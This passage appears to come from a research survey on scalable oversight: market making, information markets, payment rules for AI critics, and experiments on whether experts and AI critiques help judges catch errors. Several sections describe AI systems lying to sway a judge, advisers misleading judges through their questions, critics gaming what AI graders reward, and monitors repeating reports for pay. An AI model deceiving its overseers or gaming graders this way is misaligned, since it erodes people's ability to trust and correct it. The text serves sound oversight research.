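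The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event that people in a market are betting on. Such a trader buys shares, changes the probability of the event and profits from the resulting change in price. If the price stays stable while such traders are active, no action available to them would change it much. In Hubinger's scheme, the predictor sets the price, and arguments are the actions that could move it.

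The deliberation mechanism rewards critics for bringing a forecast closer to the truth, while market making rewards any change in the forecast and so doesn't require knowing the truth. A lie should still earn nothing if a later argument would expose it, because a well-trained predictor forecasts the person's final opinion, and the lie won't change that forecast. To make lies easier to expose, Hubinger would let the persuader question a saved copy of its earlier self and examine that copy's internal workings.

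The persuader must also care only about the current argument, a property Hubinger calls "myopia". A persuader that planned ahead might first confirm that steps seven to ten follow correctly, raising the estimate from 80% to 95%, and then reveal the missing factor. It would earn 0.15 points and then 0.85, a total of 1 point instead of 0.7. Hubinger thinks developers could check for myopia more easily here than in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides over several rounds, because any sign of planning beyond the current argument would count as a violation.

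### Objections to market making

Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, even after hearing every rebuttal. Developers also have to make two models behave as intended. Cross-examination checks only the persuader, but developers will use the predictor, so he adds a separate check in which a person monitors both models with the predictor's help. He had not tested any of this when he published the proposal.

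Readers of the post also objected that a person who no longer changes their mind may still be wrong, and that a persuader might find a message that both changes the reader's mind and makes them stop reading. One reader asked how the predictor would have handled the question of whether liberal democracy is a good idea in 1690, since people have debated it for centuries without settling it. Hubinger replied that nobody knows enough about neural networks to say what a predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

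Another objection is that market making handles long arguments less well than debate does. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, an opponent can dispute the total for one half of the list, then for half of that half, and so on, reaching a single number in about ten rounds. In market making, the person has no reason to trust the persuader's total for either half, so they have to follow all 1,023 additions. Hubinger suggested letting the persuader cite the predictor's totals for the two halves. The reader replied that these citations could be circular, with a wrong answer to 2 + 5 and a wrong answer to 8 − 5 each supporting the other.

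The process may also never settle. For example, the persuader might know the results of many coin tosses, while the person estimates the total number of heads by counting the heads revealed so far and assuming that half the remaining tosses are heads. Each revealed toss moves the estimate by half a head. A persuader that reveals one toss at a time keeps earning points, but it would earn nothing if the predictor gave the right total immediately. Hubinger replied that a truly myopic persuader would ignore its effect on the predictor's training, though he conceded that nobody yet knew whether developers could train one.

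### Selling information to a buyer who has not read it

Unlike market making, an information market lets the person choose which arguments to hear, but they have to choose what to buy before reading it. Suppose a critic offers to reveal an error in the enoxaparin chain for $50. The pharmacist can't tell whether the critique is worth $50 without reading it, and has no need to pay after reading it. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox.

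An AI buyer can get around the paradox because, unlike a person, it can delete from memory what it has inspected but not bought. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) simulated a market in which AI agents read passages from 725 research papers, decided which to buy and erased the rest from memory. The agents used the passages they had bought to answer questions for their owners. Answers improved when the agents could inspect passages before buying and when they had more to spend. The models of the time did not always choose rationally, so the researchers tested whether they would buy two rewordings of the same passage or pay extra for one of them. Choices often became more rational when a model first wrote out an argument between two characters, one who wanted the best information and one who worried about the cost.

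Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that inspection alone doesn't protect the buyer. In their example, applied here to critiques, a buyer thinks a chain of reasoning has a 10% chance of being flawed. A critic's objection raises this to 40%, but further context would lower it to 20%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the buyer values the objection at 0.31 units after reading it alone, but values the objection and context together at 0.04 after reading both. A critic who knows both will therefore sell the objection and withhold the context.

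Their remedy is recursive inspection. Before buying the objection, the AI buyer asks the market for information about whether the objection is worth buying. A rival critic can then sell the missing context. The buyer can inspect the rival's offer in the same way, and so on to a fixed depth.

The buyer must remember all the information it bought along the way. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with someone choosing between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes. One seller warns that legumes are toxic and another that rice is unhealthy. A third, consulted about the first two offers, explains that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this last fact only to choose between the warnings and then forgets it, the best remaining choice is rice, whereas a buyer who remembers it will eat boiled legumes.

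They prove that an ideally rational buyer, before seeing any offers, would expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that relies only on purchased information. They have also built a working server for such a market and suggest fact-checking as one use, but they report no experiments with it.

### The marginal value mechanism

Recursive inspection suits sellers who already have their information. When critics have to generate it at a cost, as during training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different rule, which extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one AI model send messages in turn, and after each message the judge records what they would now do. Once no copy wants to add anything, the judge looks back with all the information received and gives each message a reward of

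value of the decision after the message − value of the decision before it − cost of the message.

Suppose a hospital is about to use the recommended enoxaparin dose, and the right decision is worth $1,000 more to it than the wrong one. The first message points out the missing factor for women, so the hospital would reject the dose. The second is a reply that doctors prefer a newer formula for elderly patients, under which the dose is fine, so the hospital would accept it. The third shows that the drug's label relies on Cockcroft-Gault, so the hospital would reject the dose again. The table shows the rewards if all three messages appear and if the exchange stops after two.

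| Message | Decision after it | Cost | Reward after all three | Reward after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The factor for women is missing | Reject the dose | $10 | $990 | −$1,010 |
| 2. A newer formula supports the dose | Use the dose | $10 | −$1,010 | $990 |
| 3. The label relies on the older formula | Reject the dose | $200 | $800 | – |

The second critic can foresee the third message and so expects to lose $1,010 by sending the rebuttal. It stays silent, the first critic earns $990, and the third critic has nothing to correct. The hospital makes the right decision after reading one message.

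Now suppose the third message would cost $1,500 because it requires a search through patient records. A critic who sent it would earn $1,000 and so lose $500 overall, so no critic will send it. The second critic can then profit from its misleading rebuttal, and the first, expecting to lose $1,010, never mentions the error. The hospital uses the wrong dose without hearing any argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use an abstract version of this case to show that their mechanism can fail. They hope to prove that the buyer's loss never exceeds the cost of defending the truth. That would hold here, where the loss is $1,000 and the defence costs $1,500.

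They do prove that, in equilibrium, the first critic sends a message that no later critic can profitably undermine, and the others stay silent. If several messages qualify, the first critic chooses the one that looks most valuable on its own, which may not be the most valuable given everything the critics know. There must also be no fixed limit on the number of critics, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward.

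The proof assumes that every critic has the same information, which is reasonable for copies of one model but not for human specialists. As with a pure bounty, silence is hard to interpret, because the later critics may have found no rebuttal or may not have looked for one.

### Testing market making without people

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes's 2024 course project, showed that existing language models could play both roles in Hubinger's scheme, but it left out the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues then tried a simplified version on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025).

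In each trial, one copy of a model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy of the same model wrote one sentence intended to change that probability as much as possible, and the first copy then reconsidered. The exchange stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The questions each had two possible answers and covered common misconceptions, general knowledge and everyday moral judgments.

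Gho and colleagues compared each model's final answer with its own first answer. The headline gain of up to 10% is the average for the seven Qwen models on questions about justice. Their average gains on the other four question sets were 6 to 7 percentage points. The GPT and Llama models gained less, and their average accuracy on the justice questions fell by about a point. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models gained most, including one Qwen model that improved by 20 points on justice. The largest open GPT model got worse on four of the five sets.

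The baseline makes these gains hard to interpret, because a model that answers several times might improve without a persuader. However, in a later experiment by many of the same researchers, a small Llama model got worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, and used only questions with known answers.

Most importantly, no human judged the arguments or supplied a final belief in the experiment. Hubinger's predictor forecasts what a human will believe after hearing the arguments, but here the model revised its own opinion. The results therefore show that a critic can sometimes improve a model's answers, but not that a pharmacist would reach the right verdict or that a model trained on pharmacists' verdicts would predict them well.

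### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for such schemes. A judge who believed whatever Claude 3.5 Sonnet said would usually have been right on a set of mathematics questions, because the model chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it could pick which one to defend. But the model would have earned just as much from this judge by lying, so a future model with a reason to lie would lose nothing by doing so.

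They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. The same AI system argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. The measure is

log(judge's probability for the true answer in the first run) − log(judge's probability for the false answer in the second).

Suppose the judge assigns the true answer a probability of 80% after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 60% after hearing the case for it. The difference is then ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 100% because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means that the judge rewards honesty more than lying, a negative difference means the reverse, and zero means that it rewards both equally.

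In a small demonstration, several AI models debated 100 grade-school mathematics problems before a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which acted as judge. Some of the debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues scored these results with squared errors instead of logarithms, so the highest possible score is 2.

| What the judge had | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The question and possible answers only | 1.24 |
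| An argument for one side | 1.23 |
| A conversation with an adviser for one side | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate between both sides | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate rewarded honesty most, but only modestly more than giving the judge no help. A conversation with one adviser was far worse than no help, apparently because the adviser could use the judge's questions to mislead the judge. A hospital that lets a pharmacist question an AI critic should therefore probably let a rival critic answer too.

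The demonstration did not include market making, although the measure could apply to it. The "dishonest" models had been told to defend a wrong answer, and a model that lies without being told to may do so more skilfully. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well as the average, because even one successful lie could do serious harm.

### Markets with many AI traders

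Adding more AI critics helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on questions about common misconceptions, using the logarithmic market scoring rule. Markets of five to 40 honest copies were right 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

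The copies tended to get the same questions wrong, with a correlation of about 0.70 between their errors. If this correlation replaces the overlap in the formula that discounts critics' overlapping probabilities, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent traders, and so are 1,000. Training models to give answers that people prefer appears to be partly responsible. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The correlation between models from different families was about 0.40, which makes ten traders worth about 2.2 independent ones. A buyer of critiques would do better with critics from several developers than with many copies of the best critic, because the copies are likely to overlook the same missing factor.

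Begin and colleagues also told some of the agents to bet against the truth. When one agent in ten did so, debate was more accurate than the market (74.0% to 67.6%). When nine in ten did, the market was more accurate (59.6% to 44.0%). Misleading arguments spread quickly in the debate, whereas a trader had to spend more and more money to push the market's price further.

AI suppliers exploit crude payment rules much as people do. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with up to 60 contracts on whether datasets would be released, and paid a monitor to supply evidence. When they paid for each report instead of for new evidence, the monitor repeated old reports, and the number of contracts that the market settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation. A hospital that paid AI critics per critique could expect the same repetition, since repeating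 a critique would take them almost no effort.

Letting critics bid for work might not identify the best ones. *MarketBench* (2026) finds that AI agents don't assess their own abilities accurately enough to bid reliably, and suggests that buyers weight each bid by how much they can trust the bidder.

### Buyers who can be misled

All these designs rely on a person, or an AI system acting for one, to decide what is worth buying or believing. Supporters and critics of information markets disagree about what happens when that buyer makes mistakes.

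Supporters argue that markets generally give buyers what they want, and that most failures come from the cost of finding, checking and comparing products. A designer can remove many of these costs from a virtual market. AI sellers may trick buyers at first, but if any reliable way of checking AI systems exists, buyers will have reason to pay for it. The sellers will then learn to expect the check and stop relying on the trick. On this view, a buyer such as a pharmacist needs to recognize which sources of correction are worth paying for, but doesn't have to see through every bad argument.

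Critics reply that real markets often cause serious harm despite laws meant to prevent it, and that an AI system trained to earn money will learn to supply whatever people pay for. If buyers pay for critiques that look rigorous, the market will produce them whether or not they are rigorous. Buying a second opinion may not help, because the same buyer has to judge that too.

The supporters' argument is strongest when buyers eventually discover their mistakes, as someone who buys a bad kettle does. A hospital that believes a bad critique may never find out. Chen and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents traded goods for real people. A weaker Claude model sold a bicycle for $38 and a stronger one sold the same bicycle for $65. Participants still rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale), so people with the worse agent had little reason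 to look for a better one.

Even a capable AI buyer may misunderstand what its owner wants. In another trial that Chen and colleagues cite, agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. The participants' results averaged 0.55 on a scale based on their own rankings of the books, although 0.89 was possible. Imprecise information about their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. A hospital's AI buyer could similarly pay for objections to the wording of a chain of reasoning when the hospital cares only about the dose.

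*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests limiting the influence of persuasive writing by turning each report into a record of its claims, assumptions and cited passages. People can still read the original, but unsupported rhetoric doesn't count as evidence. This would catch an unsupported objection, but not a misleading one with accurate citations, such as the rebuttal that cites doctors' preference for a newer kidney formula.

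Much of the dispute depends on whether a correction is easy to produce and easy for the buyer to recognize. Correcting the missing factor in the enoxaparin chain meets both conditions, so a market could probably recover from a misleading rebuttal. A dispute over whether a frail patient should receive the drug at all may meet neither. To measure the difference, a buyer could have AI critics argue both for and against chains with known errors, with pharmacists as judges, and calculate the agent score difference. None of the experiments above did this with human experts.

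## Experiments: do experts find errors, and do critiques help judges?

The payment rules above assume that a careful critic finds a good share of the errors and that a judge decides better after reading a critique. Early tests were encouraging. Recchia and colleagues recount that in 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when shown AI-written critiques than they did unaided. In 2024 another OpenAI team, Nat McAleese and colleagues, trained AI critics on programs in which contractors had hidden subtle bugs. The critics caught many real bugs but also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people relying on them. People working with a critic raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone.

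Most people can check a summary against the original text. Later researchers moved to subjects where checking takes specialist knowledge. They also asked whether critics had found the real error or merely reached the right verdict, and whether people using AI help checked the AI or just trusted it.

### How FindTheFlaws was built

*FindTheFlaws* consists of five collections of step-by-step solutions and arguments. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether each solution or argument was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

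| Collection | Material | Where the errors came from | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per answer |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | A correct and a flawed solution to each of 198 science questions | GPT-4 drafts, most of which specialists revised | 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs |
| Modified TheoremQA | A correct and a flawed solution to each of 95 mathematics and science problems | Mistakes that GPT-4 inserted on request | The researchers |
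| Python650 | Arguments for and against each of 648 programs | GPT-4's arguments, some of them deliberately deceptive | Two programmers per program |
| CELS | 452 short arguments on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arguing for both answers to a question | Two or three experts per sentence |

The researchers looked for reviewers who knew each subject well. Six licensed US attorneys read the legal arguments, three experienced in contract law and three in evidence law. The main Lojban reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language. For the science questions, the researchers asked specialists to hide errors that could fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet.

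The researchers ran each program they had altered through a set of tests to confirm that it failed. When the programmers disagreed with each other or with the tests, which happened with 32 programs, a computer science lecturer decided. No such test exists for a sentence about surgery, so the researchers kept only the sentences on which the reviewers agreed.

Experts agreed most often when a computer could determine the answer. Two programmers agreed 97% of the time on whether a program worked. Pairs of experts agreed on 84% of Lojban sentences and 80% of surgical ones. Two clinicians agreed on only 61% of the exam questions, which had five options each.

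These figures can be used to check the peer comparison described earlier, which subtracts the agreement expected on different items. The surgical reviewers would have scored about 0.27 per sentence and the Lojban reviewers about 0.31, partly because flawed sentences were common. Honest critics in the worked example scored 0.115, so with these higher scores the buyer could offer less than half as much per point. But these reviewers weren't paid for agreeing, so they had no reason to coordinate.

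### How many errors the experts caught

The worked examples also assume a critic who flags 70% of flawed chains and 10% of sound ones. Recchia and colleagues measured how well people do by comparing additional reviewers' verdicts with the established ones or, for the programs, one programmer's verdicts with the other's. They also gave the same material to several AI models. The table includes o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

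| Material | Human reviewer | Flawed items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged | Flawed items o3-mini caught | Sound items o3-mini wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | One clinician | 44% | 8% | 78% | 0% |
| Legal sentences | One legal expert | 82% | 4% | 49% | 8% |
| Lojban sentences | One Lojban expert | 87% | 1% | 90% | 33% |
| Surgical sentences | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 9% | 85% | 6% |
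| Arguments about programs | One programmer | 92% | 7% | 87% | 4% |
| Programs | One programmer | 98% | 1% | 98% | 4% |

Outside the medical exam, people did better than the assumed critic. But the sentences were an easier test than a whole chain of reasoning, because the researchers had already removed the disputed ones. The clinicians may have done poorly because they read carelessly, because British and American practice differ, or because the researchers had mostly chosen questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The exam questions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

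The same model critiqued medical answers very well but missed half the errors in legal ones. In Lojban, it caught slightly more errors than the expert but flagged a third of the correct sentences as wrong. A buyer who chose an AI critic by its average score would not see these differences.

A critique also has to identify the error. In the version of the study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues added stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and measured how often each critic described the same error as the reference expert did.

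| Flawed material | Best AI model | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% |
| Legal sentences | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments with the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but bad reasoning | 40% | 26% |
| Surgical sentences | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban sentences | 87% | 87% |

The comparison favours the models somewhat, because each row compares the best of eight models with a single set of human reviewers. The human result for surgery is based on only 39 flawed sentences. Even so, by mid-2025 the best models matched or beat individual experts on most of this material, though in Lojban only o3 reached the expert's level. Models have improved a lot since then, so a buyer today should expect experts to add most where the answer depends on professional judgment or on knowledge that the models lack.

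Low detection rates make human critics expensive. The break-even bounty calculated earlier was $529 for a critic who finds 70% of errors when a fifth of chains are flawed. It would be about $630 at the legal reviewers' detection rate of 59%, and about $1,076 at the clinicians' rate of 34%.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly reject a solution without knowing what is wrong with it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. But GPT-4o named the right error in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 62% for o3-mini. A buyer who paid for verdicts would have valued the two models about equally, although GPT-4o's critiques were much less useful.

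People and models both struggled most with arguments that reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. Usually only one of the two programmers noticed any flaw in such an argument. A critic could trace a wrong verdict back to the mistake, but had no such clue when the verdict was right.

Experts can also disagree about where an error begins. To estimate how often, Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each problem and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the solution author's in 79% of the science questions and 91% of the TheoremQA problems. Some of the mismatches may be o3's mistakes, but others came from misleading statements that only some readers would call errors. A buyer who pays only for naming the exact seeded step will therefore sometimes reject a good critique. Judging the explanation as well as the step number is safer.

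Other collections mark errors step by step, mostly in mathematics, logic and science. The most similar to *FindTheFlaws* is FELM, which also locates and explains each error, but two thirds of its prompts are school mathematics, writing requests or general questions. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a newer collection, Uncontaminated Math Olympiad 2026. They gathered recently released competition problems because AI models kept reaching correct answers through illogical steps, and they suspected that the models had memorized the answers. The models still did this on the new problems. A critic who pointed out a nonsensical step in one of these solutions would be right, but would look wrong to a buyer who checked only the final answer.

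### Checking an answer after reading it

Someone who critiques an AI model's reasoning has to read the model's answer before checking it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects non-specialists. They hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban.

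For each question, participants followed the same steps:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time, and gave a new estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.
4. They gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. A random half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. People who had this guidance were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The guidance was weak. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right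 answer.

After doing their research, people in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The enoxaparin chain could easily mislead someone in the same way. A reader who looked up the drug, the formula and the usual dose would find them all correct, and could become more confident with each check without noticing the missing factor for women.

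Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may not be the only cause. Ordinary web searches may also give misleading results on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Ten people in an additional group did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main groups, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds, showing critics the model's answer pulls good and bad critics towards the model's own accuracy, which would make it harder for a buyer to tell them apart.

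Showing people both sides may help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the research, describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems. The model was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. That four-point difference was too small to establish an overall benefit. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

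In 72 cases in this experiment, a person reached the right answer even though the model had started with the wrong one. In 40 of these, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together its answers to several questions, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a model whose mistakes are consistent, and hardly at all on one skilled at deception.

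These results also cast doubt on an influential 2022 finding by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that people who consulted a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in a second task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to finish.

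A review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Together, they tended to do better than either alone when the person was more capable than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more capable. The average disadvantage did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately.

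Recchia and colleagues limit their negative result to the simple forms of help they tested and to questions with two possible answers. They did not test multi-round debates, and they expect that the bias may be weaker with expert judges. But they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges more than reading the answer a leading AI model had chosen and defended.

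### Critiques of critiques

If an answer is hard to check, a critique of it may be easier to check. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. Some answered multiple-choice questions and wrote out their reasoning. Others read two such answers, critiqued them and gave their own answer. A third group read two of these critiques along with the original answers, critiqued the critiques and gave their own answer. The table shows how often people in each group were right and how long they took.

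| Test | Answering directly | Critiquing two answers | Critiquing two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% (18 min) | 58% (17 min) | 61% (16 min) |
| Mathematics | 66% (15 min) | 83% (15 min) | 91% (15 min) |
| Chinese reading | 72% (18 min) | 79% (14 min) | 84% (10 min) |
| Visual puzzles | 65% (17 min) | 75% (16 min) | 80% (15 min) |
| Civil service exam | 70% (16 min) | 84% (15 min) | 86% (13 min) |

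Accuracy rose at every level, but so did the total work, because each critique of critiques builds on four earlier contributions. For a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues took a majority vote of five people who answered directly. In mathematics the vote was right 82% of the time, well below the 91% for critiques of critiques. On the civil service exam the figures were 84% and 86%, a difference of only one or two questions, since each test had 64.

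The time savings were modest. The case for using AI critics and a human judge depended on a pharmacist weighing competing arguments in five minutes instead of spending 40 on the chain of reasoning. In these tests the largest drop was from 18 minutes to ten, and there was no saving in mathematics. Short exam questions may understate the benefit, since people have to read the question and the passage at every level, but the results give little support for an eightfold saving.

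Wen and colleagues then had the same people judge the work of AI models on harder tests. In mathematics, people were right 44% of the time on their own and 69% after reading two answers from a model with 72 billion parameters. Adding two critiques by the model raised this to 70%, and adding a further level of critiques lowered it to 66%. In English, the corresponding figures were 34%, 67%, 64% and 72%. Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers, while its critiques had small and inconsistent effects. With a model a tenth of the size, the first round of critiques added three percentage points in mathematics and eight in English.

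Models that critiqued each other without human help did little better than they had on their first attempt. A 14-billion-parameter model gave the right answer in its critique 56% of the time when one of the two answers it saw was right, but only about 1% of the time when both were wrong. These were fairly small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's leading models would do.

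### Debate before a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues used more recent models to test whether a strong critic can help a weaker judge recognize wrong answers. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for its view. A weaker model then gave a verdict. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that had written the solution. A computer could check every solution, so the researchers knew which verdicts were correct.

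| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly. In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. The judge did not have to be good at the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the logic puzzles on its own, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

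One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram of points and lines, in which a particular sum had a given value. The proposed program rejected a request only if the sum was smaller than the number of points, n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after checking that it worked on the examples supplied with the problem. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail, with three points and a sum of three, when the minimum is five. The judge needed only simple arithmetic to confirm this case, which Marro and colleagues call a witness, and rejected the program.

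In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge made a table of checks and wrote in it that the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case. The judge had not looked at the code, so it dismissed the critique with high confidence.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where debate helped, judges had done some checking of their own in at least 91% of the debates they judged correctly. For gpt-oss-20B, that share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debate, perhaps because having a critic made checking seem unnecessary. The paper recommends testing the critic's advantage and the judge's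 checking before relying on a critic. A buyer could do this with a small set of known errors.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed all later replies, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests that one well-supported critique may be worth nearly as much to a buyer as a long exchange, and would cost much less.

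That may not hold during training, when models learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge. Letting the solution's author reply to the critic helped this judge more than it helped a stronger one, and the weak judge then nearly matched the stronger judge's accuracy without the reply.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that a simpler instruction to the judge made the gain smaller, though still significant, in one of the successful pairings. In both tasks, a judge can settle an objection by working through an example or checking a grid. The experiments did not include disputes about professional judgment, which cannot be settled this way.

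### AI systems as judges

An AI judge may also favour some styles of explanation regardless of their quality. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in *FindTheFlaws*, where a Claude model decided whether each critic had named the same error as the reference expert. If Claude recognized the error more readily in an AI critic's wording than in a doctor's, the gap between the models and the clinicians was smaller than it appeared.

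A critique market with an AI judge could have the same problem. If a pharmacist and a language model both critique the enoxaparin chain, a judge built on that model might favour the model's critique even when the pharmacist's is better. Hiding the critics' names might not help, because the judge could be responding to style. A buyer could at least use a judge from a different developer and have experts regrade a sample of its decisions.

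AI judges may share people's confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues' work on this bias cites several studies that found it in language models. So an AI judge that reads a confident chain of reasoning before the critique may be slow to accept a sound objection.

Critics may also learn what AI judges reward. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, the theoretical worry about paying for persuasion already applies to a model people use.

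### Whether pay made a difference

Most of these experiments tested what critics and judges can do, not how they respond to incentives. Neither Recchia and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws* nor Wen and colleagues' tests of repeated critique compared payment rules, and the critics in the debate experiments were AI models, which were not paid. Only the research on confirmation bias varied the rewards, and it did so in limited ways.

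The earlier experiment paid each of its 192 participants £18.16. All of them could also earn a £6 bonus, but the researchers told only half about it. To earn it, a participant had to question GPT-3.5 well enough that the model, after imitating their approach, would gain at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. Nobody earned it, although one person raised the model's score from 75% to 84.9%. Participants couldn't tell during the task whether they were on course for the bonus, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a bounty for each confirmed error.

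The larger experiment paid its two waves of participants differently. The first 67 people received $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. The remaining 39 received the same amount plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. People without the research guidance were 74% accurate in both waves, while those with it were 72% accurate in the first wave and 75% in the second. The researchers did not assign people to waves at random, and they changed the instructions at the same time, so the bonus may not have caused the improvement. Even people offered the $15 bonus became more confident in wrong AI answers after researching them.

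The bonus also gave them little reason to look for GPT-4's mistakes. Someone who always copied its answer would have been right 75% of the time and earned an average bonus of $11.25 per question. Someone who caught half of its mistakes and never rejected a correct answer would have been right 87.5% of the time and earned $13.13. A very good critic would therefore have earned only $1.88 more per question, for about 20 minutes of research. If GPT-4 had been wrong on half the questions, the same skill would have added $3.75, which is one reason to include plenty of seeded errors when testing critics.

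A direct test of incentives for critics need not cost much. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a bonus for finding seeded errors raises the share that critics catch from 45% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the buyer would need about 170 readings of flawed chains from critics offered the bonus and another 170 from critics on a flat fee. At $74 per reading, the critics' time would cost about $25,000. Adding an equal number of sound chains, to see whether the bonus also produces more false alarms, would bring the total to about $50,000. If each critic read many chains, the buyer would need somewhat more readings, because the same critic's results tend to be similar.

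## Observation: how experts are paid for AI feedback today

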